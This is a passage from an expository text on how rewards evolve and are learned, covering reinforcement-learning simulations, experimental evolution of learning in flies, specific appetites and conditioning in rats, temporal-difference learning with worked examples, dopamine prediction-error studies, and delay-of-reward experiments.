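The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached a similar conclusion about human preferences. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do best to care only about how many descendants it had, but an agent without that understanding benefits from caring about intermediate things such as food and sex.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by varying how many steps ahead the bird could plan. They used the three corridors again but let the bird see the worm. A bird that could not plan at all moved at random whatever its reward was. A bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead could always find a route to the worm, and no reward function beat a simple reward for eating. Between these extremes, adding a reward for novelty helped a great deal. In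 some cases it helped at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

In the next experiments, the bird could plan without limit but had other weaknesses. In one, it again could not see the worm from a distance. In another, it could not tell two dark squares apart. In a third, its model left out the way the wind from a fan depended on where the worm was. The table shows worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

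| Weakness | Reward for eating only | Best reward found | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the worm | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Confuses two dark squares | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Misunderstands the wind | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The first row compares the results with a bird that keeps track of where the worm could be. The other two rows compare them with the best possible bird that goes around the difficult squares. The best rewards in those two experiments strongly penalised moves whose results the bird kept predicting wrongly, so it learned to take the longer route. The reward function that was best with the dark squares also worked well with the wind, where the bird got 78.2 worms.

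Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner without limits would gain nothing from a reward other than the real objective. Their first experiment is consistent with this, but they don't prove it. If they are right, what an animal should find rewarding depends on its abilities as well as its environment. Two species that eat the same food in the same forest could need different rewards if one plans further ahead.

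### Letting the evaluation evolve

In the simulations so far, the experimenters searched for good rewards themselves. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, had already let rewards evolve by mutation and inheritance. Their simulated creatures lived among plants and predators, and each inherited two neural networks. The *evaluation network* scored how good the creature's situation was, and stayed the same for life. The *action network* determined the creature's moves and changed with experience. If a move raised the score, the creature became more likely to make that move again. Its offspring inherited the original settings of both networks, with mutations, but nothing it had learned.

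Populations that could both evolve and learn usually survived longest. Populations that could only learn outlasted those that could only evolve. This fits the idea that a rough sense of what is good is easier to get than a complete set of correct actions, because a creature with a tolerable evaluation network can learn the actions.

Batali and Grundy point out that the evaluation network's task was easy because its inputs included the creature's health and energy, the two quantities that determined which creatures died and which reproduced. In their own simulations, the creatures saw only a four-digit binary number for the state of the world, and nothing indicated which digits mattered for fitness. The world had 16 states, the creatures could take four actions, and populations of 60 evolved for several hundred generations. Even so, useful evaluation networks evolved in some cases. Their outputs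 did not match fitness exactly, and some of the distortions helped the creatures act well, much as a reward for novelty helped the bird in the corridors.

Learning reliably improved results in only one of the three worlds tested. In that world, one simple rule determined which states were good and another determined where each action led, but a creature with fixed responses needed a much more complicated rule that combined the two. Evolution could find the first rule, and learning could supply the rest. The creatures' inborn responses also improved over the generations, leaving less to learn. This was possible because the world was the same in every generation.

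### Simulations that reward fitness directly

Two more recent projects skipped the proxies and calculated rewards from genes. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020), an agent's reward at each time step is the number of agents alive, each counted according to the share of genes it has in common with the first:

$$r_t^i = \sum_{j \text{ alive at } t+1} k(g^i, g^j)$$

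The *kinship* $k$ is the fraction of positions at which the gene lists $g^i$ and $g^j$ agree. If an agent has 32 genes and two living relatives, one sharing 16 of those genes and the other 8, its reward is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, where the 1 is for itself. When the agent dies, it gets a final reward for all the copies of its genes that will be alive afterwards, with later copies counting for less.

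The agents gathered food, attacked each other and reproduced. At first, they learned to attack everyone. Then they became better at finding food and had more offspring. Violence within families rose until the agents learned to spare their relatives. In the end, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill them and take their food. Populations trained this way grew larger than those produced by a standard evolutionary algorithm, and when the two kinds met, the standard populations were driven to extinction.

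This apparent counterexample to the claim that animals can't learn from fitness directly relies on a reward that Abrantes and colleagues accept is possible only in a simulation. The program had to count every copy of every gene in the world at each step, and to estimate what would happen after an agent's death from the prospects of its surviving relatives. The learning also continued over many simulated histories, with the same neural networks controlling one agent after another. The experience of an agent that died young could therefore still affect how later agents behaved, whereas an animal's brain can't be reused in another animal after it dies.

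Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent its own payoff plus the payoffs of others, weighted by genetic similarity. The agents played Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which a helper lost $c$ and its partner gained $b$. An agent gained from helping if its similarity to the partner was greater than $c/b$. If the helper lost 1 and the partner gained 3, for instance, an agent gained from helping any partner that shared more than a third of its genes. In a population of 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six genes, the agents learned to follow this rule, known as Hamilton's rule. Without the weighted payoffs, they learned never to help.

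Here the program had exact values for every similarity and added up the payoffs straight after each meeting, so the agents learned only from immediate results. Rosseau and colleagues write that in a world with space, time and limited food, it is less clear how to calculate fitness, and a reward no longer has one obvious cause. They leave such worlds to future work. In both projects, fitness could act as a teaching signal because the programmers removed the obstacles that keep animals from using it.

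### When learning is worth having

Learning takes time, and an animal makes mistakes while it learns. An animal born with the right response avoids the delay and the mistakes. Some kinds of environmental change make learning useless, although people often say that learning evolves in changeable environments. In *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning*, the biologist David Stephens (1991) distinguished how well one generation's environment predicts the next one's from how well an animal's early experience predicts the rest of its life.

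We can see why both matter from a simplified case. Suppose that one of two colours of berry is safe in each generation, and that red is the safe one in a fraction $p$ of generations, where $p$ is at least one half. A bird with an inborn preference for red chooses correctly with probability $p$. A bird that goes by its first taste chooses correctly with probability $q$, the chance that this taste is a good guide to later berries. If learning has a cost $k$ on the same scale, it is worth having when

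$$q - p > k$$

If red is safe in 60% of generations and the first taste is right 90% of the time, learning is better than an inborn preference for red as long as the ability to learn lowers fitness by less than 0.3. If red is safe in 95% of generations, the inborn preference is better. It is also better if the first taste is right only half the time, because a bird that learns from that taste does no better than chance. Selection then favours ignoring experience even though the environment changes a great deal.

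Biologists have tested this on fruit flies, which breed fast enough to evolve in the laboratory. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental Evolution of Learning Ability in Fruit Flies*, gave flies orange and pineapple jellies on which to lay eggs. For a few hours, one jelly contained bitter quinine. The researchers then offered both jellies without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the one that had not been bitter. They switched which fruit was bitter each generation, so an inborn preference for either fruit was no use. From about the 15th of 51 generations, the flies were clearly better at avoiding the jelly that had been bitter hours earlier. They also did better with new flavours, so they had not just evolved a response to orange and pineapple. In tests, they learned faster and remembered for longer.

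Mery and Kawecki later found that larvae from the selected populations competed less well when food was scarce. This suggests that the ability to learn has a disadvantage of its own, on top of the mistakes an animal makes while learning.

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of Change in the Evolution of Learning and Unlearned Preference*, varied the two kinds of predictability separately. They controlled how reliably the bitter taste of quinine showed flies where not to lay their eggs, and how often the same choice was best from generation to generation. After 30 generations, flies had become better learners where experience was reliable and the best choice kept changing. Selection worked against learning where the best choice was stable and experience was a poor guide. These experiments support the model directly, because the researchers set the conditions in advance instead of guessing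 what a species had faced in the past. They provide less evidence about how rewards evolve, because the flies already had an innate dislike of quinine when the experiments began.

### Appetites for missing nutrients

A *specific appetite* is a preference for food that contains a nutrient the body lacks. Two of these appetites show the division between innate and learned in the same animal. One is for salt. In the 1930s, the American psychobiologist Curt Richter removed the adrenal glands of rats, which made them lose salt in their urine. Rats normally die of this, but those that had salt water available drank enough of it to survive. Later experiments found that rats short of sodium for the first time in their lives prefer salt almost as soon as they taste it, without having to learn that it will make them better.

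The appetite for thiamine, or vitamin B1, works differently. Rats that lack thiamine come to prefer food that contains it, but they don't seem to recognise the vitamin by taste. The psychologist Paul Rozin found in the 1960s that these rats turn against the food they ate while ill and eagerly try new foods. They keep avoiding the old food even after they recover. So the rats learn from feeling ill and feeling better, and the same ability can work for other deficiencies that make them ill. It works less well when they have many foods to choose from, because they can't easily tell which one helped.

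Stephens's model may explain why the two differ. Salt has always tasted the same, so an inborn response to it is reliable in every generation. Thiamine occurs in many foods with different flavours, and their availability depends on where the rat lives. This is plausible, though nobody has tested it by letting rats evolve under both conditions.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

The innate and the learned part can also combine in a single response. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) studied rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever came out of the cage wall as a sound played. After eight seconds it went back in, and a tube squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. The rats found this disgusting and soon began to avoid the lever, and one even pressed itself against the opposite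 wall.

The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that cause a strong need for sodium. When the lever next appeared, no salt water followed it, so the rats could not find out that salt now tasted good. They still went straight to the lever and sniffed and gnawed at it.

If the rats had stored only a value for the lever, based on what had followed it in the past, that value would have been strongly negative, and they would have needed new experience to change it. Instead, the lever seems to have reminded them of the salt itself. They had learned that salt followed the lever, and an innate mechanism determined what salt was worth to a body in that condition. They needed both the association and the mechanism, because their genes held no information about levers and they had only ever experienced salt as nasty.

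Innate knowledge of this kind does not guide every learned action. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and stopped both devices from delivering rewards. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, although sugar water would have helped them more. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever.

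One difference may be how close the outcome was. The salt came the moment the metal lever retracted, while Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press, walk to a food tray and push open its flap. Rats that had learned the task hungry and were tested full kept pressing at a high rate but rarely opened the flap. The smell of food near the tray could explain part of this. A later experiment by the same group tested the steps more systematically and found that a change in the body's needs affected actions close to the food more immediately than earlier ones. For the earlier steps, the rats relied more on what they had learned the food was worth.

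## How value spreads from a reward to the events that predict it

The rats with the Dead Sea salt had an easy association to learn, because nothing came between the lever and the salt. A bird looking for fruit may have to follow a hedge to a wood and then cross the wood to find the right bush. Only the fruit is sweet, so for the hedge to attract the bird, value has to spread from the fruit to the bush, then to the wood, and then to the hedge.

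### Rewards that an animal has learned

In early research on secondary rewards, the psychologist John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees at Yale to put poker chips into a machine that delivered one grape per chip, according to Natural History's *Pick from the Past*. A chimpanzee that reaches for a chip may want only the grape and treat the chip as a tool for getting it, even though the chip looks like a typical secondary reward.

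*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues that tested whether a cue becomes rewarding in itself or is wanted only as a way to get the reward. Rats first saw a visual cue that came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them sugar water with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill and turns them against whatever they have just consumed. When the rats were later given a lever that produced only the cue, they still pressed it. They should not have done so if they wanted the cue only as a way to get sugar water, so the cue had become rewarding in itself.

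Punishers can be learned in the same way. Rats avoid pressing a lever if it turns on a cue that used to come before electric shocks. There is also evidence that a cue can become rewarding because it signals that an expected shock will not come.

Rigoli suggests that secondary rewards evolved because they simplify decisions. The drawback is that an animal may keep working for a cue after the outcome has lost its value, as Parkinson's rats did.

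### Cues that predict other cues

In *second-order conditioning*, a cue gains its effect by coming before another cue rather than the reward. Pavlov's colleague Frolov showed a black square to a dog before sounding a metronome that already made it salivate. In his lecture on the experiment, reprinted by Classics in the History of Psychology, Pavlov describes the square as a new cue that depends on the metronome for its effect.

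Holland and Rescorla later ran a classic version with controls, and *SSCC TD* describes the design. Rats saw a 12-second light 84 times and received two food pellets during its last two seconds. They then heard a click followed by the light 16 times, without food. One control group received the light and the food at separate times, and the other received the click and the light at separate times. The rats that had experienced both pairings came to respond to the click, although food had never followed it.

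Such a cue can also be a reward. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, rats pressed a lever for a cue that had been paired only 12 times with another cue that predicted food. But when the experimenters paired two neutral cues and only later followed the second one with food, the rats would not work for the first.

### Temporal-difference learning

In older theories of conditioning, such as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a learner corrects a prediction only by comparing it with the reward at the end of a trial. These theories can't explain why rats respond to the click, because no reward ever follows it. In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed *temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, in which a learner also corrects a prediction by comparing it with the next prediction.

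The method relies on a property of value. All the rewards after the present one carry at least one factor of $\gamma$ in the formula for value. If we take that factor out, what remains is the value of the next situation:

$$V(\text{now}) = E\big[r + \gamma V(\text{next})\big]$$

While the learner's estimates are still wrong, the two sides differ. The difference on any one step is the *reward prediction error*, written $\delta$:

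$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

The learner then corrects its estimate by part of the error:

$$V(\text{now}) \leftarrow V(\text{now}) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $V(\text{now})$ is the learner's estimate of the value of the situation it is in, and $V(\text{next})$ is its estimate for the situation it enters next.
- $r$ is the reward it receives on the way from one to the other. It is often zero.
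- $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, makes later rewards count for less, as in the formula for value.
- $\alpha$, the *learning rate*, is the fraction of the error that the learner corrects at once, a number between 0 and 1.
- The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old estimate on the left.

Suppose the light has a value of 1 because food followed it earlier, and the click has a value of 0. With $\gamma = 1$, the first time the light follows the click, the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the click gains value without any food. When the light then ends without food, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the light loses value. The click can therefore gain value only while the light still has some. The order of training also matters, because if neither cue has value yet, the error is zero and the click gains nothing.

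### A worked example

In this example, an animal passes through four situations in a fixed order and receives a reward of 1 after the fourth. The run then ends, so there is no further value to add. All values start at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 1.

On the first run, the animal moves from situation 1 to situation 2 and gets no reward. Situation 2 has a value of 0, so the error is 0 and the value of situation 1 stays at 0. The same happens in situations 2 and 3. After situation 4 the reward arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of situation 4 rises by half of that, to 0.5.

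On the second run, situation 3 leads to situation 4, which is now worth 0.5, so situation 3's error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and its value rises to 0.25. The reward is now only partly a surprise, so situation 4's error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and its value rises to 0.75. Continuing like this gives the following values.

| After run | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
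| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

The first situation gains no value until the fourth run, when it gains only 0.0625. The errors also move backwards, which we can see by listing the error on leaving each situation.

| During run | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
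| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

After enough runs, all four values approach 1 and all these errors approach 0. But if the animal cannot predict when a run will start, one error never goes away, because the appearance of situation 1 always takes the animal from a value near 0 to a value near 1.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values would settle at about 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so they would still draw the animal forward at every step. Discounting makes sense if a later reward might not come, and it keeps the total finite when rewards could go on forever.

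### What the method achieves, and at what cost

TD learning breaks the prediction of a distant reward into a series of predictions about the next step. When the animal leaves situation 1, it can correct its estimate of that situation's value using only that estimate and the value of the situation it has reached. It doesn't have to wait for the reward or remember afterwards which estimates to correct.

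The error can also guide action. A wrong turn in a maze may do no harm until the rat reaches a dead end many steps later. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, point out that once each place has a value, the error shows immediately whether a turn was good. A very simple creature could keep going while the error is positive and pick a new direction at random when it isn't. A model with this rule reproduced how bees choose among flowers that give varying amounts of nectar.

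One drawback is that this method needs many repetitions. In the example, situation 4 passes 0.9 on the fourth run, but situation 1 does not pass 0.9 until the twelfth. With ten situations instead of four, the first would gain nothing until the tenth run, and then only about 0.001. A higher learning rate makes each gain larger, but value still moves back only one situation per run, and a learner that corrects the whole error each time overreacts to chance outcomes. If the bird that ate the poisonous berry learned only in this way, its illness would lower the value of whatever it did last, and it would have to repeat the same day more than twenty times before the berry lost any value. Eligibility traces, which are fading records of recent events, can reduce the number of repetitions needed.

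The learner must also be able to tell the situations apart. Suppose situation 2 looks exactly like the start of a dead end that the animal enters equally often. The two places then share one estimate, which settles around 0.5, too low for one and too high for the other. The error also spreads to situation 1, whose value is learned from that estimate. TD learning assumes that the current situation contains everything relevant to what comes next, and a bird that has only glimpsed a hedge may not have all that information.

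Real rats also learn more about a cue than a single value. In an experiment by Rescorla that Rigoli describes, a light predicted food and a tone predicted the light. After the food had lost its appeal, the rats stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. TD learning can explain the response to the tone, because the tone's stored value would not change until the rats heard it again and found out what followed. But by the same reasoning, they should have kept responding to the light. They seem to have remembered which food the light predicted, much as the Dead Sea rats remembered the salt.

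### Dopamine and the prediction error

The best-known evidence that brains use something like TD learning comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Many of their fibres run to the *striatum*, a region deep in the brain involved in choosing actions. Schultz and colleagues compared TD learning with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received fruit juice after touching a lever when a small light came on.

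Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired in response to the light instead of the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped well below its normal rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

The formula for $\delta$ matches each result. An unexpected reward of 1 gives an error of 1 − 0 = 1. Once the monkey expects the juice, the error is 1 − 1 = 0. When expected juice fails to arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. The burst at the light corresponds to the unpredictable start of a run, when value rises although $r$ is still zero.

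The neurons also burst again when a fully expected drop of juice came half a second early or late. To account for this sensitivity to timing, Schultz and colleagues treated each moment after the light as a separate situation with its own value. In their simulation, two cues came at steps 10 and 20 and the reward at step 60, and over many trials the error moved back to the cue at step 10. But the model can't work unless the brain represents those moments, and they acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how it might do so.

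The results also provide little evidence about learning from punishment. Between 55 and 80% of the neurons responded to rewards, but puffs of air to the hand or drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce the same bursts. Very few neurons responded to cues that predicted something unpleasant. The dip in firing when juice is missing resembles a negative error, but these recordings are not evidence that the same neurons would teach a bird to avoid a poisonous berry.

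*Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a later experiment that tested whether the signal reflects the sum of future rewards, as the definition of value requires, or only the next one. Monkeys did a task with several steps in which the chance of reward rose towards the end. The sum of expected rewards was highest in the middle of the sequence, and the neurons' responses closely followed the errors calculated from this sum.

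### From matching the error to causing the learning

Dopamine neurons' firing could match a formula without causing learning. Researchers can test whether it does cause learning by making the neurons sensitive to light and switching them on through an optical fibre. Bech and colleagues review such experiments, in which mice spent more time wherever they got the stimulation and learned to press a lever for it. Some kept pressing even when a foot shock came with the stimulation. Reducing the neurons' firing could make mice avoid a place or an action. These results support the update step, in which a positive error strengthens what came before it and a negative error weakens what came before it.

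In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward with dopamine. Mice smelled one of two odours for a second. On 75% of trials with one odour, the researchers then stimulated dopamine fibres in the *nucleus accumbens*, the lower part of the striatum. They adjusted the stimulation to release about as much dopamine as a drop of water would. Nothing followed the other odour.

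During up to 30 days of training, dopamine in five mice gradually began to rise at the first odour and to dip when the expected stimulation did not come. Three control mice without the light-sensitive protein showed neither change, so dopamine alone was enough to start moving the signal back to the cue. But the new responses were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water, so a natural reward probably adds something the stimulation lacked.

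The training also strengthened the odour responses of some neurons in the nucleus accumbens. Their activity lasted through the wait for the stimulation, as an estimate of value should. Campbell and colleagues then stimulated this type of neuron in untrained mice, in seven patterns. Dopamine jumped when the stimulation began and dipped when it stopped, so it followed changes in the activity of these neurons. During long, steady stimulation, dopamine settled slightly below its normal level.

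Discounting predicts that last detail. If value stays at 1 and there is no reward, the error is $\gamma \times 1 - 1$, which is zero if $\gamma$ is 1 and negative if it is smaller. The researchers estimated from the responses that $\gamma$ was 0.53 per second. These experiments therefore bear out the comparison $\gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$, which earlier recordings had only suggested. In a separate test with real water rewards, they switched off the nucleus accumbens with a drug. Dopamine then rose less at the cue and much more at the expected water, while its response to unexpected water did not change. Without the estimate of value, the mice's dopamine neurons responded to a predicted reward as if it were less expected.

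### Does the signal really move backwards?

In the table of errors, the largest error moves from the reward to the first situation through the situations in between. For a long time, recordings mainly showed a response at the reward before training and a response at the cue afterwards. That change could also happen without anything moving, if the response at the reward faded while a separate response at the cue grew.

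Amo and colleagues found the intermediate stage in 2022. During learning, the dopamine response shifted gradually from the time of the reward to the time of the cue, as the TD error does. Medical Xpress (2022) quotes their conclusion that this establishes "a long-sought link between dopaminergic activity and the TD learning algorithm". The result supports the feature that most distinguishes the algorithm from its rivals, which is that it passes value back step by step from each moment to the one before. In *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice*, the signal also moved to an earlier cue. It first appeared when the spouts that delivered the reward came into reach. Once the mice had to use an instruction cue to choose the right spout, the signal became weaker when the spouts came into reach and stronger at the cue.

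Other results fit less well. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, the dopamine response to an expected reward shrank within a single session, while the response to the odour that predicted it took weeks to develop. Some delay is normal in TD learning. By the fourth run of the example, the error at the reward has fallen from 1 to 0.125, while situation 1 has a value of only 0.0625. But the mice licked in anticipation of the reward long before the odour produced much dopamine, so their licking does not seem to have depended on a large dopamine response to the odour.

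### Neurons with different time horizons

The basic algorithm has one discount factor, $\gamma$, so it can give a small reward soon the same value as a larger one later. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 in one second and a reward of 2 in two seconds both have a value of 0.5. A second learner with a $\gamma$ of 0.9 would give them values of 0.9 and 1.62. An animal with both sets of values could tell the two cases apart.

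Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, looked for such differences between dopamine neurons. They trained eight mice with four odours, which signalled water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. On average, the neurons fired less for longer delays, as discounting implies. But some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined slowly as the delay grew. Among the 50 neurons analysed, $\gamma$ averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A neuron one standard deviation above the average would keep about 38% of the value of water 3.75 seconds away, and one a standard deviation below would keep only about 2%.

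The researchers could use the neurons' combined responses to work out when the mice expected the water. They also recorded 43 of the neurons in a second task, in which the mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward. The neurons' discount factors in the two tasks were correlated ($r = 0.45$), which suggests that the time horizon is partly a lasting property of the cell.

This may explain why people and animals don't discount delayed rewards the way TD learning does. In TD learning, a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each second of delay, which is called *exponential* discounting. People and animals usually show something closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, where the fraction lost each second shrinks as the delay grows. A mixture of exponential discounters can look hyperbolic. If we average two neurons with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3 per second, a reward of 1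 is worth 0.6 after one second, 0.45 after two and 0.38 after three. It loses 40% of its value in the first second, 25% in the second and 16% in the third. Masset and colleagues found that exponential curves described single neurons better than hyperbolic ones. They did not find that a neuron's discount factor correlated with how eagerly the mouse licked in anticipation, so it is still a hypothesis that these neurons explain an animal's patience.

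In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) likewise treat dopamine neurons as carrying a map of future reward instead of one average. But laboratories differ in their estimates of how much of its value a reward keeps for each second of delay. Campbell and colleagues note that their estimate of 0.53 is close to the 0.56 from Masset's group, while Sousa's group estimates about 0.9. After five seconds, a reward would keep about 4% of its value at 0.53 and 59% at 0.9. Part of this range may come from where the neurons send their fibres. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* describes dopamine signals in rats whose time horizons are longest in the lower striatum and shortest in its upper outer part.

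### Signals beyond simple TD learning

Dopamine also responds where there is no value to predict. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, 14 rats experienced pairs of neutral cues without any reward, so an error in predicting reward should have been zero throughout. Dopamine still rose at each cue, and the rise shrank with repetition. Fading novelty could explain the shrinking, but the study concludes that dopamine also depended on how predictable each cue was. Some researchers reject the prediction-error account altogether, and *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* favours a model in which animals learn by looking back from a reward to its possible causes.

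Value can also reach places that an animal has not just visited. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) measured dopamine in rats foraging freely in a maze where the rewards changed. As a rat ran towards a reward, dopamine rose in proportion to the value of each location, so the researchers could track how those values changed with experience. Some value spread back step by step along the path the rat had taken, as in TD learning. But values also changed elsewhere in the maze, which suggests that the rats used knowledge of its layout to infer how a new reward changed the value of routes they had not just run.

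## Why delay between event and reward makes learning hard

Value can spread from the fruit to the bush, the wood and the hedge because the bird passes them in order and each one predicts the next. The bird that fell ill in the afternoon had no such chain. After eating the berry it drank, bathed and hid from a hawk, but none of these events caused or predicted the illness. To learn from an outcome like this, an animal has to connect two events separated by unrelated ones.

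### How much harder a delay makes the problem

A longer delay gives the animal's record of an event more time to fade. It also allows more events to occur that could have caused the outcome instead. These events may have good or bad results of their own, which hide the effect of the one that mattered.

Suppose something happens every two seconds. A reward that arrives one minute after its cause then has about 30 candidate causes. If the record of an event keeps 90% of its strength each time something new happens, the record of the true cause will have faded to $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, of its original strength by the time the reward arrives.

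Suppose the true cause adds 1 to the animal's total reward, while each of $n$ other events adds or subtracts 1 at random. The random part of the total then has a typical size of $\sqrt{n}$. If the animal averages over $N$ repetitions, this shrinks to $\sqrt{n/N}$. The animal therefore needs $4n$ repetitions for the effect of the true cause to be twice the remaining noise.

| Delay | Candidate events | Strength of the record | Repetitions needed |
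|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 | 59% | 20 |
| 1 minute | 30 | 4% | 120 |
| 1 hour | 1,800 | practically 0 | 7,200 |

Having many candidate events would not by itself be much of a problem for an animal with a perfect memory. Suppose one kind of event comes before every reward, and 30 others each come before half of the rewards by chance. After one reward, about 15 of the 30 remain candidates. After five rewards about one remains, and after ten almost certainly none. With 1,800 other events instead of 30, the animal would need only about six more rewards to rule out as many, leaving the same number of candidates. But it would have to remember everything that happened in the hour before each reward.

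A record that faded more slowly would help only partly. It would need to keep about 99.8% of its strength per event to have 4% left after an hour. The records of the hour's other events would then be at least that strong, so far more events would be candidates for the true cause than when records fade quickly.

### Why the early experiments disagreed

Early studies of delayed reward gave very different results. John B. Watson found that rats digging through sawdust to reach food learned just as fast when they had to wait 30 seconds before eating. Warden and Haas found that even a five-minute wait did not slow rats' learning in a maze. But Hamilton, and later Wolfe, found that a one-minute wait made rats learn a maze much less readily.

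Perin (1943), in *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient*, attributes the disagreement to where the rats waited. Watson's rats and those of Warden and Haas went straight into the feeding compartment, where a perforated lid kept them from the food. The compartment and the food under the lid were immediate secondary rewards, so only the eating was delayed. Hamilton and Wolfe kept their rats outside the feeding compartment during the delay, so those rats did not get this immediate reward.

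Perin trained five groups of rats with delays of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 30 seconds before food, using 25 rats in each group except the last, which had 16. Even the rats with a two-second delay got faster at responding less quickly than those fed at once, and they were still slower after 50 trials.

In 1948, the psychologist Robert Grice tried to remove every cue that could connect a rat's choice to the food that came later. His rats chose between a black alley and a white one, and only the white one led to food. The colours changed sides from trial to trial, so a rat could not reliably find the food by always turning the same way. After either choice, the rat waited in a grey compartment and then entered a grey goal box. Apart from the food, its surroundings were the same after a right choice as after a wrong one.

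Under these conditions, a delay of half a second slowed learning considerably. With five seconds the rats needed hundreds of trials, and with ten seconds some had still not learned after more than a thousand. Grice then let other rats eat in a goal box of the same colour as the alley they had chosen. With the same five-second delay, these rats learned much faster, presumably because white had become a secondary reward that they received as soon as they entered the white alley.

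Barnes (1978) writes in *Place of Delay and Interference in Long Delay Learning* that psychologists took results like Grice's as proof that animals cannot learn unless a primary or secondary reward follows immediately. On this view, any apparent learning over a delay is really a series of associations over short intervals.

A cue can bridge the delay without lasting through all of it. Barnes describes an experiment by Bixenstine in which a light blinked as a rat approached its food trough, to signal that eating would bring an electric shock some time later. For one set of rats, the light also blinked for the last three seconds before the shock. These rats learned to hold back from eating when the light blinked, although it was off for most of the delay. Blinking just before the shock could make the light itself a punisher, and the light also blinked close enough to the time of eating to discourage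 the rats from eating.

### Pressing a lever for food that comes later

Later experiments showed that rats can learn despite longer delays than Grice's results suggested. In 1990, Kennon Lattal and Suzanne Gleeson reported that rats learned to press a lever, and pigeons to peck a key, when food came up to 30 seconds later with no signal in between. The experimenters had not trained the animals to press or peck beforehand.

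Dickinson, Watt and Griffiths (1992), in *Free-operant Acquisition with Delayed Reinforcement*, varied the delay between a lever press and food. Hungry rats could press the lever whenever they liked, and the first press in any second brought food after a fixed delay. The rats learned to press at delays of up to 32 seconds. At 64 seconds, they pressed no more than control rats whose food did not depend on their own pressing. The comparison matters because free food can make a rat more active, which may lead it to press the lever more often without having learned anything about it.

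Rats did learn to press a lever for food delayed by 64 seconds if they spent time in the chamber, with no lever present, before every session. One explanation is that rats may attribute the food to the chamber instead of the lever press, because the chamber is present both when they press and when the food arrives. Spending time in the chamber without getting food gives them evidence that the chamber isn't the cause.

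This explanation predicts that free food during the extra time should undo the benefit. Dickinson, Watt and Varga tested this with a 32-second delay in *Context Conditioning and Free-operant Acquisition under Delayed Reinforcement*. Time in the empty chamber again helped rats learn, and free food during that time reduced the benefit.

The brain also treats immediate and delayed rewards in partly different ways. Cardinal and Cheung (2005), in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, gave rats two levers. One produced a food pellet after 0, 10 or 20 seconds, and the other did nothing. Normal rats learned more slowly with a delay and ended up pressing less often. They may never have fully learned that pressing brought food, or they may have valued delayed food less.

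Cardinal and Cheung had destroyed the core of the nucleus accumbens in some of the rats. These rats learned well when food came at once, but worse than normal rats with a 10-second delay and much worse with a 20-second delay. The damage had a similar effect on rats that had learned the task before the operation. It did not make rats less sensitive to the difference between one pellet and four, so a general loss of interest in food is an unlikely explanation.

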